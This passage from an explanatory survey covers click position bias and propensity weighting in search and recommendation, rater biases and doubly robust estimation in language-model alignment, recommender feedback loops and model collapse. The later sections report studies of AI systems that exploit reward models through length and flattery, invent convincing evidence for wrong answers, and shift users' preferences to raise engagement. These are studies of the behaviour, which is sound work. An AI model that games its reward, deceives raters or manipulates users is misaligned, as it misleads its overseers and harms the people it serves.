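Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, provide a partial check on how separate the fields are. They studied 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in language processing, vision and machine learning, with NeurIPS as the only machine learning conference and no retrieval conferences. Their main data set has 573,126 links between papers, but many of these are not citations. They used a program to find sentences in which authors state a limitation, a plan for future work or a disagreement, and then extended the links to other pairs of papers with similar content. Two of the six types of link require only very similar abstracts and a suitable gap between publication dates. Because papers in the same field tend to use the same words, this method would make fields look separate even if their members regularly read each other's work.

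Muntakim and colleagues repeated the analysis on 138,049 real citations among the same papers. Real citations crossed the boundaries 35 to 100% more often than the inferred links, but the pattern was similar. The table compares the real citations with the earlier count.

| Citing field → cited field | Li and colleagues, 2000–2024 | Muntakim and colleagues, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Web and retrieval → itself | 4.4 | not covered |
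| Language → itself | 4.6 | 1.99 |
| Vision → itself | 5.3 | 2.12 |
| Machine learning → language | 0.3 or less | 0.38 |
| Machine learning → vision | 0.3 or less | 0.65 |
| Vision → machine learning | 1.1 | 1.12 |

The self-citation figures look very different mainly because their baselines differ. Muntakim and colleagues compare each field's citations only with that field's own total, so language processing, which supplies 41% of the papers, could score at most 1/0.41, or 2.4, even if it cited only itself. Its score of 1.99 means that roughly four in five of its citations within the sample go to other language processing papers.

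The two counts agree better on citations between fields. In both, machine learning cites its neighbours less than chance would predict, though less extremely so in the second, and vision cites machine learning slightly more than chance. Muntakim and colleagues conclude that all six pairings of different fields fall below chance, but their figure of 1.12 for real citations from vision to machine learning contradicts this. Relative to chance, language and vision cite each other least, at 0.06 in one direction and 0.11 in the other. None of this shows how separate search is, but the agreement makes machine learning's low figures in the first count more credible.

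### How the boundaries looked earlier

The citation record for language processing goes back further. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers in the field's main archive. About 5% of the field's citations went to its own papers in 1980, 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues consider this a worrying turn inward. But the percentages aren't adjusted for the field's size, and the field was tiny in 1980, so researchers had few papers from their own field to cite. By 2022 the share had only reached the average for the 23 broad fields they compared.

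They also measured the diversity of citations, as 1 minus the sum of the squares of each broad field's share. If 80% of citations come from one field and 20% from another, the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. The index for citations to language papers fell from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.31, a sign that fewer readers outside computing use the work. The index counts all of computer science as one field, so it can't show a gap between search and machine learning.

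Over the whole period that Wahle and colleagues studied, 11.5% of the citations from language papers to the branches of computer science went to information retrieval and 11.1% to machine learning. They assigned papers to branches by title, abstract and keywords, whereas Li and colleagues went by conference. A paper about search at a language conference therefore counts as retrieval in the first study and as language processing in the second. So some of the citations to retrieval may reflect an interest in search as a topic without any contact with the people who attend SIGIR.

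Search research is also divided internally. Jansen and Rieh (2010), in *The Seventeen Theoretical Constructs of Information Searching and Information Retrieval*, compared people who study how searchers behave, mostly trained in library and information science, with people who build retrieval systems, mostly trained in computer science. They found "limited exchange of research" between the two groups, which kept to their own journals and meetings. They picked out 17 basic ideas from the literature and judged that the groups were converging on eight, standing still on six and moving apart on three, but they did not count citations.

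One idea that divided them came from Calvin Mooers, who argued in 1959 that people will avoid an information system when having the information is more trouble than not having it. For example, an engineer might prefer not to find a report that means redoing a month's work. Researchers who studied searchers took up this idea, while those who built systems mostly assumed that delivering more relevant information is always good. These are Jansen and Rieh's own judgements from 16 years ago, but they suggest that training can divide researchers even when they work on the same problem.

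### Recommendation papers at SIGIR

Search and recommendation look much less separate in conference programmes than in the ratios. SIGIR is nominally the retrieval conference, but a great deal of recommendation research appears there. In a word count of the 2020 papers, described in the blog post *"Recommendation" is the most popular term at the SIGIR 2020 conference* (2020), "recommendation" appeared far more often than "search". SIGIR's *Overall Program* (2025) lists full-paper sessions called "RecSys: Collaborative Filtering" and "RecSys: LLMs".

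The strongest evidence is a dispute over SIGIR 2025. Researchers complained on X that the conference had rejected 35% of submissions without review, most of them about recommendation. Xiangnan He, an author of three of the most-cited papers in the web and retrieval group, concluded that SIGIR had excluded the subject. The blog post *Is SIGIR 2025 desk-rejecting RecSys manuscripts only to reverse its decision later?* reports the reply of Suzan Verberne, a programme chair. She said that the chairs had checked whether each paper suited SIGIR or belonged elsewhere, such as at the data mining conference KDD, and that "by far" most of the papers they sent to reviewers were about recommender systems.

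Neither source gives the exact proportion, because one counts words instead of papers and the other counts papers sent to reviewers, not those accepted. But surveys of recommendation research suggest the same pattern. Of the 71 conference papers in *Advancements in Recommender Systems* (2024), 19 came from RecSys and 15 each from SIGIR and CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. SIGIR was the most common conference in *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (2024).

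Search and recommendation researchers therefore share a major conference, and presumably many reviewers, in a way that neither group does with machine learning researchers. They don't necessarily share ideas, since someone can present a recommendation paper at SIGIR, cite only other recommendation papers and skip the sessions on search. The 2020 blog post suggests that so many recommendation papers go to SIGIR because a widely used ranking of conferences rates it above RecSys, so a paper there does more for its author's career. The dispute suggests that some search researchers see these papers as coming from outside their field.

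### Ideas that leave no citation

Citations are also a poor record of what people learn from one another. A reference in a long list of related work counts as much as one to the paper that supplied the central method, and some borrowed ideas are not cited at all. Reward models and the search-ranking method RankNet share a formula from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. A researcher can credit Bradley and Terry without mentioning search, even though search engineers had spent years applying the formula to a similar problem.

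Researchers carry ideas with them when they change fields. Li and colleagues followed the 3,000 most productive authors in each field and found frequent movement in both directions between artificial intelligence and information systems, the category that covers much of retrieval, with a net flow of 116 towards artificial intelligence. A search researcher who makes that move still knows what the search field has learned about clicks, even if their next paper doesn't cite it.

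Companies probably matter even more. Li and colleagues report that 40 to 60% of web and retrieval papers in each period had an author from industry, compared with 11% of machine learning papers in 2020 to 2024. These figures are approximate because Li and colleagues identified companies by keywords such as "tech", which can also appear in university names. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)*, selected 53,471 papers by keyword and found that RecSys was among the ten most common conferences only for papers that academics and company researchers wrote together.

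Google, Microsoft and Alibaba publish in several of these fields, and Google and Microsoft run both search engines and chatbots. An engineer at such a company can take a colleague's code for correcting biased clicks and use it in another product without writing a paper. Code also passes between companies, since anyone can copy the scoring method in the feed code X has published without citing the research behind it.

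## Why is a click not a plain record of what people want?

A search engine can record clicks easily, whereas relevance judgements require people to read and assess pages. But users look at the first ten or so links and click the most promising ones, even if a much better page is further down. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims (2002) argued against counting each click as a vote for the page, which is the simplest way to learn from clicks. He used figures from LASER, an experimental search engine for Carnegie Mellon's computer science pages. Three versions of LASER differed substantially in quality when people judged their rankings, yet the average position of the links that users clicked was nearly the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04.

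Joachims proposed treating clicks as comparisons. Suppose a searcher clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If she read down from the top, she passed over link 2 before clicking link 3, so she probably thought link 3 looked better. By the same reasoning, link 7 looked better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 yields no comparison because no link was above it.

To test this, Joachims built a program that pooled the results of five search engines. About 20 people at the University of Dortmund used it in late 2001, and Joachims used their clicks on 260 queries to train a new ranking function. He then merged the new ranking with Google's into a single list, so that however far down the list searchers read, they had seen almost the same number of links from each. Searchers clicked more of the new ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. On the other 46, they clicked the same number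 from each or clicked nothing. The users were computer scientists who often searched for scientific papers, so the experiment shows that clicks can tune a ranking to a small group but gives little evidence about the public.

### What eye tracking added

The comparisons depend on people reading from the top, but a click log doesn't record what people read. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, therefore recorded where searchers looked. They asked 34 Cornell students to answer ten questions, starting from Google, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29. The students mostly read downwards. They looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

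The first result might have been better, or the students might have trusted Google's order. To separate these explanations, the researchers secretly altered the rankings for a new group, of whom 16 produced usable data. Six students saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of the 16 suspected anything. Separate judges assessed how promising each result's summary looked. The table covers the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one of them.

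| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

In the normal order, students chose the better result 19 times out of 20 when it came first and 2 times out of 7 when it came second. If order had no influence, the two rates would be similar. The numbers are small, and the significance test assumes that the searches are independent, although all those in the normal order came from six people. But the swapped lists show the same pattern. Position bias, the tendency of higher items to attract more clicks whatever their quality, thus has at least two sources. People look less at lower results, and they also trust the ranking when choosing among results they have seen.

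Clicks also depended on the rest of the list. In the reversed lists, students clicked results that the judges rated worse on average, so a click can mark an excellent result on one page and only the least bad result on another. Clicks are more reliable as comparisons between results on the same page. When a student clicked one result after skipping another, the judges agreed with the implied preference 80.8% of the time, and with one another 89.5% of the time.

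Such comparisons still have a serious weakness as training data. They arise only when someone prefers a lower result to a higher one, so they always contradict the order shown, and a program can satisfy all of them by reversing the list.

### The examination model

A different approach is to model how a click comes about. In the examination model, a searcher first has to see a result and then has to judge it relevant:

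P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant)

In the simplest model of clicks, the chance that a searcher sees a result depends only on its rank, and searchers click a result if they see it and it is relevant to them. Take 1,000 searches about a flood, with a news story at the top of the page and the council's list of closed roads lower down. Searchers see the news story 90% of the time, and it is relevant to 40% of searchers, so it receives 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 360 clicks. They see the council's list 30% of the time, and it is relevant to 60% of searchers, so it receives 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 180 clicks.

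The news story got 360 clicks and the council's list got 180, but searchers had a 0.9 chance of seeing the story and only a 0.3 chance of seeing the list. Dividing each count by that chance gives the clicks to expect if every searcher had seen both results. The news story would get 360/0.9 = 400 and the council's list 180/0.3 = 600, which puts the list first.

Statisticians call the probability of observing something its propensity, and had long used this kind of division in surveys and medical studies. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, worked out how to train a ranking with it. Let o be 1 if a searcher sees a particular result and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if the result is relevant to her and 0 if not. A click, c, is then o × r. The log contains c but neither o nor r. Propensity weighting uses c/p in place of r, where p is the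 probability that o is 1. Since r and p are fixed for that searcher and result, the average of c/p is

E[c/p] = E[o] × r / p = p × r / p = r

If a user has probability p of seeing a relevant result, the estimate of its relevance is 1/p when she sees it, which is too high, and 0 when she doesn't, which is too low. These errors cancel on average, which is what "unbiased" means here. The calculation doesn't require knowing which unclicked results she saw.

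The same argument extends to whole rankings, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of its relevant results, so a lower score is better. With raw clicks, putting the news story first scores 360 × 1 + 180 × 2 = 720, and putting the council's list first scores 900. With weighted clicks, the scores are 1,600 and 1,400, so training would put the council's list first.

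Searchers also click on irrelevant results by mistake. This makes the estimates wrong, but the best ranking still scores best if people who see a result are more likely to click it when it is relevant, and if their click rates for the relevant and irrelevant results they see are each the same at every rank.

### What the correction costs

Propensity weighting makes estimates less stable. When searchers see the council's list 30% of the time, the estimate of 600 has a standard deviation of about 40. If they saw it only 1% of the time, ten people would see it, six would click, and each click would count as 100. The estimate would still average 600, but its standard deviation would be about 244. A common remedy, called clipping, treats very small propensities as larger than they are. Raising the propensity from 1% to 10% cuts the standard deviation to about 24, but the average estimate falls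 to 60, which is far too low.

In simulations, the unweighted method did better when there were few clicks. With more clicks, the weighted method came close to a ranking trained on complete human judgements. The unweighted method hardly improved, because more clicks reduce random error but not a bias that is present in every click.

Joachims and colleagues estimated the propensities, the chances that a searcher looks at each rank, by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one. A page is equally relevant in either position, so if it receives 30 clicks per 100 searches at the top and 10 at rank five, searchers must look at rank five a third as often. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every click's weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. Underestimating a small propensity does more harm than overestimating it, because it gives a few clicks very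 large weights.

They tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks and seven days of swaps. In merged lists like those of 2002, the weighted ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It beat a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

Weighting clicks can't help an item that searchers never see, because its propensity is 0 and it has no clicks to weight. If the council's list never reaches the results page, the log contains no evidence that anyone wanted it. This lack of evidence can get worse if the engine keeps retraining on its own log. The engine has to show such items sometimes, even though this makes some results worse.

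### When the examination model is wrong

The eye-tracking study had already found that people trust the top result, which the simple model leaves out. This trust makes them click it too often even when they have seen it and it is irrelevant, so the rate of mistaken clicks depends on rank. Division alone can't correct for this, so *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) subtracts the extra clicks before dividing. Suppose that, among people who see the top result, 90% click if it is relevant and 40% click if it isn't. A result that is relevant to 20% of them gets clicks from 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Subtracting 40% leaves 10%, and dividing that by the difference between 90% and 40% recovers the 20%.

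The hardest test of these methods used logs of 1.2 billion search sessions released by the Chinese search engine Baidu. In the original experiments, none of four corrections beat a method that ignored position bias. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found reasons to distrust that comparison, including that a random ordering of the test documents scored higher than every method in it. They cleaned the data and ran the comparison again. Several estimation methods showed strong position bias, so correcting it should have helped. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The choice of loss function and text features mattered much more.

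This is a setback for a method that researchers had mostly tested on simulated clicks. However, experts and searchers may want different things, especially when a query is ambiguous and the expert has to guess what the searcher meant. Researchers cannot tell from the Baidu logs whether searchers would have preferred the corrected rankings, and would need a live test to find out.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines another possible cause of failure, the ranking system that produced the log. If that system always puts the same kind of page at the same rank, nobody can tell from the log whether the page gets clicks because of its quality or its position. Separating the two effects requires pages that move between ranks, or pages with similar features at different ranks. Even then, if the model of relevance is too simple, the ranking system's choices can increase the error.

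### The same correction for recommendations

Recommendation has a similar problem, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Netflix Prize contestants predicted ratings that customers had chosen to give, so their scores were weak evidence of how well they could predict opinions of films people avoided. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares a recommendation to a medical treatment, where a doctor who knows how some patients fared on a drug still has to estimate how the others would have fared.

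In a simplified version of a published example, 1,000 pairings of viewers and films deserve five stars and 1,000 deserve one. Viewers rate half the films they would love but only 5% of those they would hate, so the service receives 500 fives and 50 ones. A program that predicts five stars for everything is wrong by four stars on 50 of these 550 ratings, an average error of 0.36. A program that predicts four stars for the loved films and two for the hated ones is always wrong by one star, so it looks worse. But over all 2,000 pairings, the first program's average error is 2.0, twice the second's. Propensity weighting recovers the 2.0 from the recorded ratings by dividing each error by the chance that the viewer rated the film: (50 × 4 / 0.05) / 2,000 = 2.0.

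Schnabel and colleagues built the weights into matrix factorisation and tested the method on ratings of randomly chosen items, which avoid the selection problem. On Yahoo's song ratings, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. On a collection of coats rated by 290 online workers, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. For the songs, the researchers estimated the propensities using a small sample of random ratings. The standard method didn't use this sample, which may explain part of the larger gain. For the coats, they had to rely on facts about the shoppers and the coats.

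This lesson spread easily between fields, partly because the same people worked in more than one of them. Joachims and Swaminathan worked on both the search and the recommendation papers, and the recommendation paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to *A Brief History of Recommender Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), Joachims also taught a 2018 course on the subject, with examples mostly from search and recommendation.

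A click can mislead even after correction for exposure, because a person may click on a headline and then dislike the article. *MTRec* (2025) distinguishes this error from position and exposure bias, and tries to infer satisfaction from what people do next. Its live test on a video platform found a 7% rise in viewing time, but viewing time is also behaviour, so it may not show satisfaction either.

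### Raters see both answers

The comparisons used to train language models seem to avoid the exposure problem. A paid rater has both answers on the screen, so in the examination model each has a chance close to 1 of being seen, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. The parallel with clicks therefore fails at this point, and the main source of bias is how the rater judges the answers. (A chatbot user who rates a single answer is in a different position again.)

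The best-documented bias is towards length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the answers raters choose, and that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight skew. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the skew in human choices was consistent but modest. Raters do sometimes choose the shorter answer, and *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of comparisons in which they did so even though the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

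A modest preference can have a large effect because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to an answer's score for every extra hundred words. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that is 100 words longer and otherwise equal has a 55% chance of winning. A language model that learns to add 500 words gains one point, which raises the chance to 73% and can outweigh a real difference in quality.

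Formatting and tone have similar effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained on preferences tend to overvalue lists, jargon and flattery as well as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds bold type and exclamation marks ("Sure!") to the list. The evidence on confidence is thinner. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public chatbot comparison site, warns that people may favour longer, more confident answers with more emojis even when the information is no better. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites an experiment in which RLHF raised human approval but barely changed correctness, and the models learned to invent or select more convincing evidence for wrong answers.

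Attention still affects which answer raters choose. *compar:IA* also describes "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired, unmotivated or unable to assess the content may assume that longer answers are better. A rater who skims two long answers is like a searcher who reads only the top of a page, except that no log records which sentences the rater skipped.

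Some of the preference for length is also reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Removing the effect of rank loses nothing a searcher cares about, since she doesn't want a page because it is at rank one, but removing the effect of length can remove detail that the rater wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two ways of reducing the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting human choices. On prompts where raters preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper mainly argues that correcting one such bias can redirect training towards others.

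The closest equivalent to swapping two search results is changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with school mathematics problems, which can have both short and long correct solutions. An older reward model gave wordy solutions higher scores, while some of the newest overcorrected and gave them lower ones. The test works because the right answer is known. It is much harder to tell which extra sentences are padding in advice on whether to sell a house near a river.

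### What doubly robust alignment corrects

Exposure does matter for comparison data in one respect, because training leads a model to write answers that no rater has seen. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often raters would prefer a new model's answers to those of the reference model, which wrote the answers in the data.

A researcher could train a preference model to predict raters' choices and apply it to a new model's answers, but the result will be wrong if the preference model is wrong. The researcher could instead reweight the choices raters actually made. Each answer's weight is the probability that the new model writes it, divided by the probability that the reference model does. This is a form of propensity weighting, and it fails if the reference model's probabilities are wrong. The doubly robust method starts with the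 preference model's prediction and adds a weighted average of that model's errors on the raters' actual choices.

Suppose the reference model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, the new model always gives a long one, and raters prefer long to short 70% of the time. Counting two identical answers as a tie, the true rate at which raters prefer the new model is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Among 1,000 comparisons between two of the reference model's answers, 320 contain one answer of each kind, and raters choose the long one in 224. A bad preference model that gives every answer an even chance predicts 160, which is 64 too few, and puts the overall rate at 0.50. Each long answer has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, which the formula halves to 2.5 because each comparison contains two answers. The correction is therefore 64 × 2.5 / 1,000 = 0.16, which raises the estimate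 to 0.66.

If the preference model is right instead, its errors average zero, so the correction disappears even if the weights are wrong. The method needs only the model or the weights to be right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so it is smaller still. Unlike many reward models, the method doesn't have to assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

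The method assumes that the reference model has a reasonable chance of writing anything the new model might write. Search engines face the same limit with pages they never show. The method also takes the raters' preferences as its target. If 70% of raters chose the long answer only because it looked thorough, 0.66 is still the correct estimate, and training on it favours long answers.

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimate on generated film reviews, where the true preference rate was known to be 0.681. When both models were wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. The error was much smaller when at least one model was right. They then trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The models' summaries won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.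 On dialogue, one version of their method did only about as well as standard direct preference optimisation. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the winners in these tests, so the win rates may partly reflect a language model's stylistic biases.

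## What happens when a system learns from behaviour it has shaped?

Propensity weighting corrects one log for the ranking that produced it. A service that retrains every day has a further problem, because each new ranking affects the behaviour the next one learns from. These feedback loops can work through the data, the users or the supply of text. A news app gets no clicks on articles it doesn't show, so its choices limit the data it collects. A reader who sees flood stories all week may become more interested in floods. Text that a chatbot writes can end up on the web and in the training data of later chatbots. Researchers have used simulations and proofs to work out what each loop could do, but they have much less evidence of how strong the loops are on real services.

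### Two equally good articles

Suppose a news app has two equally good articles, A and B, with one click each. The app shows each new reader one of them, chosen at random in proportion to past clicks, and every reader clicks. If the first reader gets A, A has two of the three clicks, and the next reader gets A with probability 2/3. After two readers, A has three of the four clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, B has three with the same probability, so the chance of two clicks each is also 1/3.

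The same pattern holds for any number of readers. Any particular sequence of n readers in which k get A has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability that exactly k readers get A is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 98 readers, A is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 99 of the 100 clicks. There is a 20% chance that one article has at least 90 of them, although neither is better. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 1.

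Statisticians call this process a Pólya urn, because it is like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. The share settles over time, and after 10,000 clicks, one more click moves it by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. An analyst who sees A hold steady at 90% would naturally conclude that readers prefer it, and a longer log from the same app would not correct the mistake.

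Showing articles in proportion to their clicks eventually favours the better one. The news story was relevant to 40% of searchers and the council's list of closed roads to 60%. If readers click only what is relevant to them, the story will have roughly 10,000 clicks by the time the list has a million, though early luck can change this figure a lot.

A ranker that always shows the article with the most clicks does much worse. The first click breaks the tie, and the story gets that click with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. From then on, the app shows every reader the story. Ranking by click rate is safer but can fail in the same way. If the app tries each article once, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the story gets a click and the list doesn't. The list's rate is then 0, and the story's rate can never fall that low, so the app never shows the list again.

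### Communities that become more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the data loop for a community of 100 users. Each user has fixed tastes, so any change in behaviour must come from the recommendations. Ten new items arrive in every round, and each user picks one item she has not had before. She knows roughly how much she would like each item, but its rank in the recommendations also affects her choice. The simulation multiplies her expected enjoyment by rank^−0.8, so she picks the tenth item over the first only if she expects to like it more than six times as much.

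The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. The ordinary ones used overall popularity, item content, matrix factorisation or the choices of a user's friends. In one condition, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, it retrained in every round after the tenth.

The researchers measured how alike two users' behaviour was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each read ten articles and have five in common, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then subtracted the same pair's score under the ideal recommender, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

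After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they would have under the ideal recommender, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened to pairs of users with similar tastes and to random pairs. Among random pairs, the popularity recommender had the largest effect and the content-based one the smallest. Users who got less enjoyment had generally become more like their nearest neighbour, which suggests that people with unusual tastes lose most, although a correlation can't establish the cause.

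Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated more of their choices on a few items. Two services could therefore have equally similar users but differ greatly in how many authors find an audience. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could both reduce the excess similarity and increase enjoyment.

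### What exploration costs

Weighting needs some data on each item. The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing items other than the current favourite to learn about them. Suppose the app is stuck on the news story and starts showing the council's list in a random 10% of views. After 1,000 views, about 100 readers have seen the list and about 60 of them have clicked on it, give or take 5. That is clearly better than the story's 40%, so the app can switch to the list and gain about 20 clicks per 100 views.

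If the app keeps exploring after the switch, it shows the story in 10% of views and loses 2 clicks per 100 views. These losses fall on particular people, including anyone who opens the app during a flood and gets the less useful page. The losses are also much higher with a large catalogue. If there are 100,000 articles, 100 exploratory views cover at most a thousandth of them, and most of those articles will be poor choices for the readers who see them.

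More careful methods explore where the uncertainty is greatest. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tested one that gives each item the score

click rate + √(2 ln(1 + t (ln t)²) / T)

where t is the number of rounds so far and T is the number of times the system has shown the item. After 1,000 rounds, a story with a click rate of 0.40 over 990 showings scores 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. A list with three clicks from ten showings scores 0.30 + 1.47 = 1.77, so the app shows the list next. The bonus shrinks as evidence builds up, and the app gradually stops spending views on items that are clearly worse. But it still has to show every new item at least once.

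### When recommendations change what people want

Exploration solves less of the problem if recommendations change the user. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who has some level of interest in each of 100 items and sees five of them per round for 5,000 rounds. She clicks an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−interest), which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 99% at 5. For a typical reinforcing item, a click raises her interest by a small fixed amount and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. For other items, the effects are reversed.

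Under these and many similar rules, her interest in any item the system keeps showing eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. Jiang and colleagues call this degeneration. Even random recommendations cause it, so with a fixed set of items the recommender can only affect the speed. In the simulation, a recommender given her exact current interests caused faster degeneration than two that had to learn them by exploring, and random choice caused the slowest. All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to about five items.

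Adding a little random noise to the fully informed recommender also sped up degeneration, because the noise uncovered items in which the user's interest grew faster, while larger amounts slowed it. The best remedies were continuous exploration and a catalogue that grew at least in proportion to time, so that the system never had to show any one item an unlimited number of times. The result depends heavily on the assumption that interest reinforces itself and people never get bored, which is doubtful for most news stories.

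The recommender that caused the fastest degeneration chose items by how strongly they would move the user's interest, and this also maximised clicks in the long run. Training for long-run results could therefore favour changing users over serving them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training produces such a strategy. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its readers easier to predict.

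The researchers first used a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate, and programs given ordinary training usually didn't. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the reward had not changed, programs often learned to cooperate, because the outer loop selected copies that benefited from their own earlier moves.

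In Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, showing an article on a topic always increases a reader's interest in that topic, and readers who like the top article use the service more. Adding the same kind of outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of readers shifted faster too, typically ending with a single type of reader. The drift in interests was built into the simulation, so the finding is about what the outer loop adds to it. A developer could introduce this problem while tuning a system, without changing what the system is scored on. One proposed fix was to rotate the learning programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

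*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested planning over a long horizon. Its simulated users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see, and some preferences make users more predictable. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers also scored each recommender's choices by the users' starting preferences, and by the preferences the users would have developed with random recommendations.

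| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement by shifting users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Including the other two scores in the objective avoided most of this, but also reduced engagement somewhat. The short-horizon recommender also shifted preferences, though less. An extended abstract on the same approach, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), had already warned that a short horizon is not a complete safeguard.

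The penalty raises a difficult question about which preferences count. People change their minds for good reasons, and a recommender that held a reader to last year's interests would serve her poorly. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat the two extra scores as warning signs, not as definitions of what is good for someone.

### What has happened with real users

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of it happens in practice. Studies of real users mostly measure what people consume, which is easier to observe than what they want. In 2014 Tien Nguyen and colleagues examined years of records from the film site MovieLens and found that its recommendations became slightly narrower over time. But the range of films users consumed narrowed less among those who followed the recommendations than among those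 who ignored them, so the recommender was probably not the main cause.

A randomised experiment on Spotify, which David Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020, gives stronger evidence. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their own listening, and others got podcasts that were popular with people like them. Personalisation increased podcast streams by about 29%. As the simulations predict, it made each person's listening less varied, by about 12%, but it increased variety across all users by about 6%, so they became less alike. The experiment compared personalisation with recommendation by popularity, which made random pairs of users most alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, so the two results are compatible.

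Changes in opinion have been harder to find. In four experiments reported in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people use an imitation of YouTube with politically balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant had limited effects on participants' policy views. However, the exposure was short, whereas the effects in the simulated loops build up over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Recommendations clearly change what people consume on real services, but it remains unproven that a long-horizon recommender has reshaped users' preferences in the way the simulations describe.

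### Models that train on their own output

A system can also influence the content that is produced and later used for training. Writers may deliberately tailor their work to a ranking system, but a language model can affect later training data without anyone intending it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a similar data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text, an effect called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

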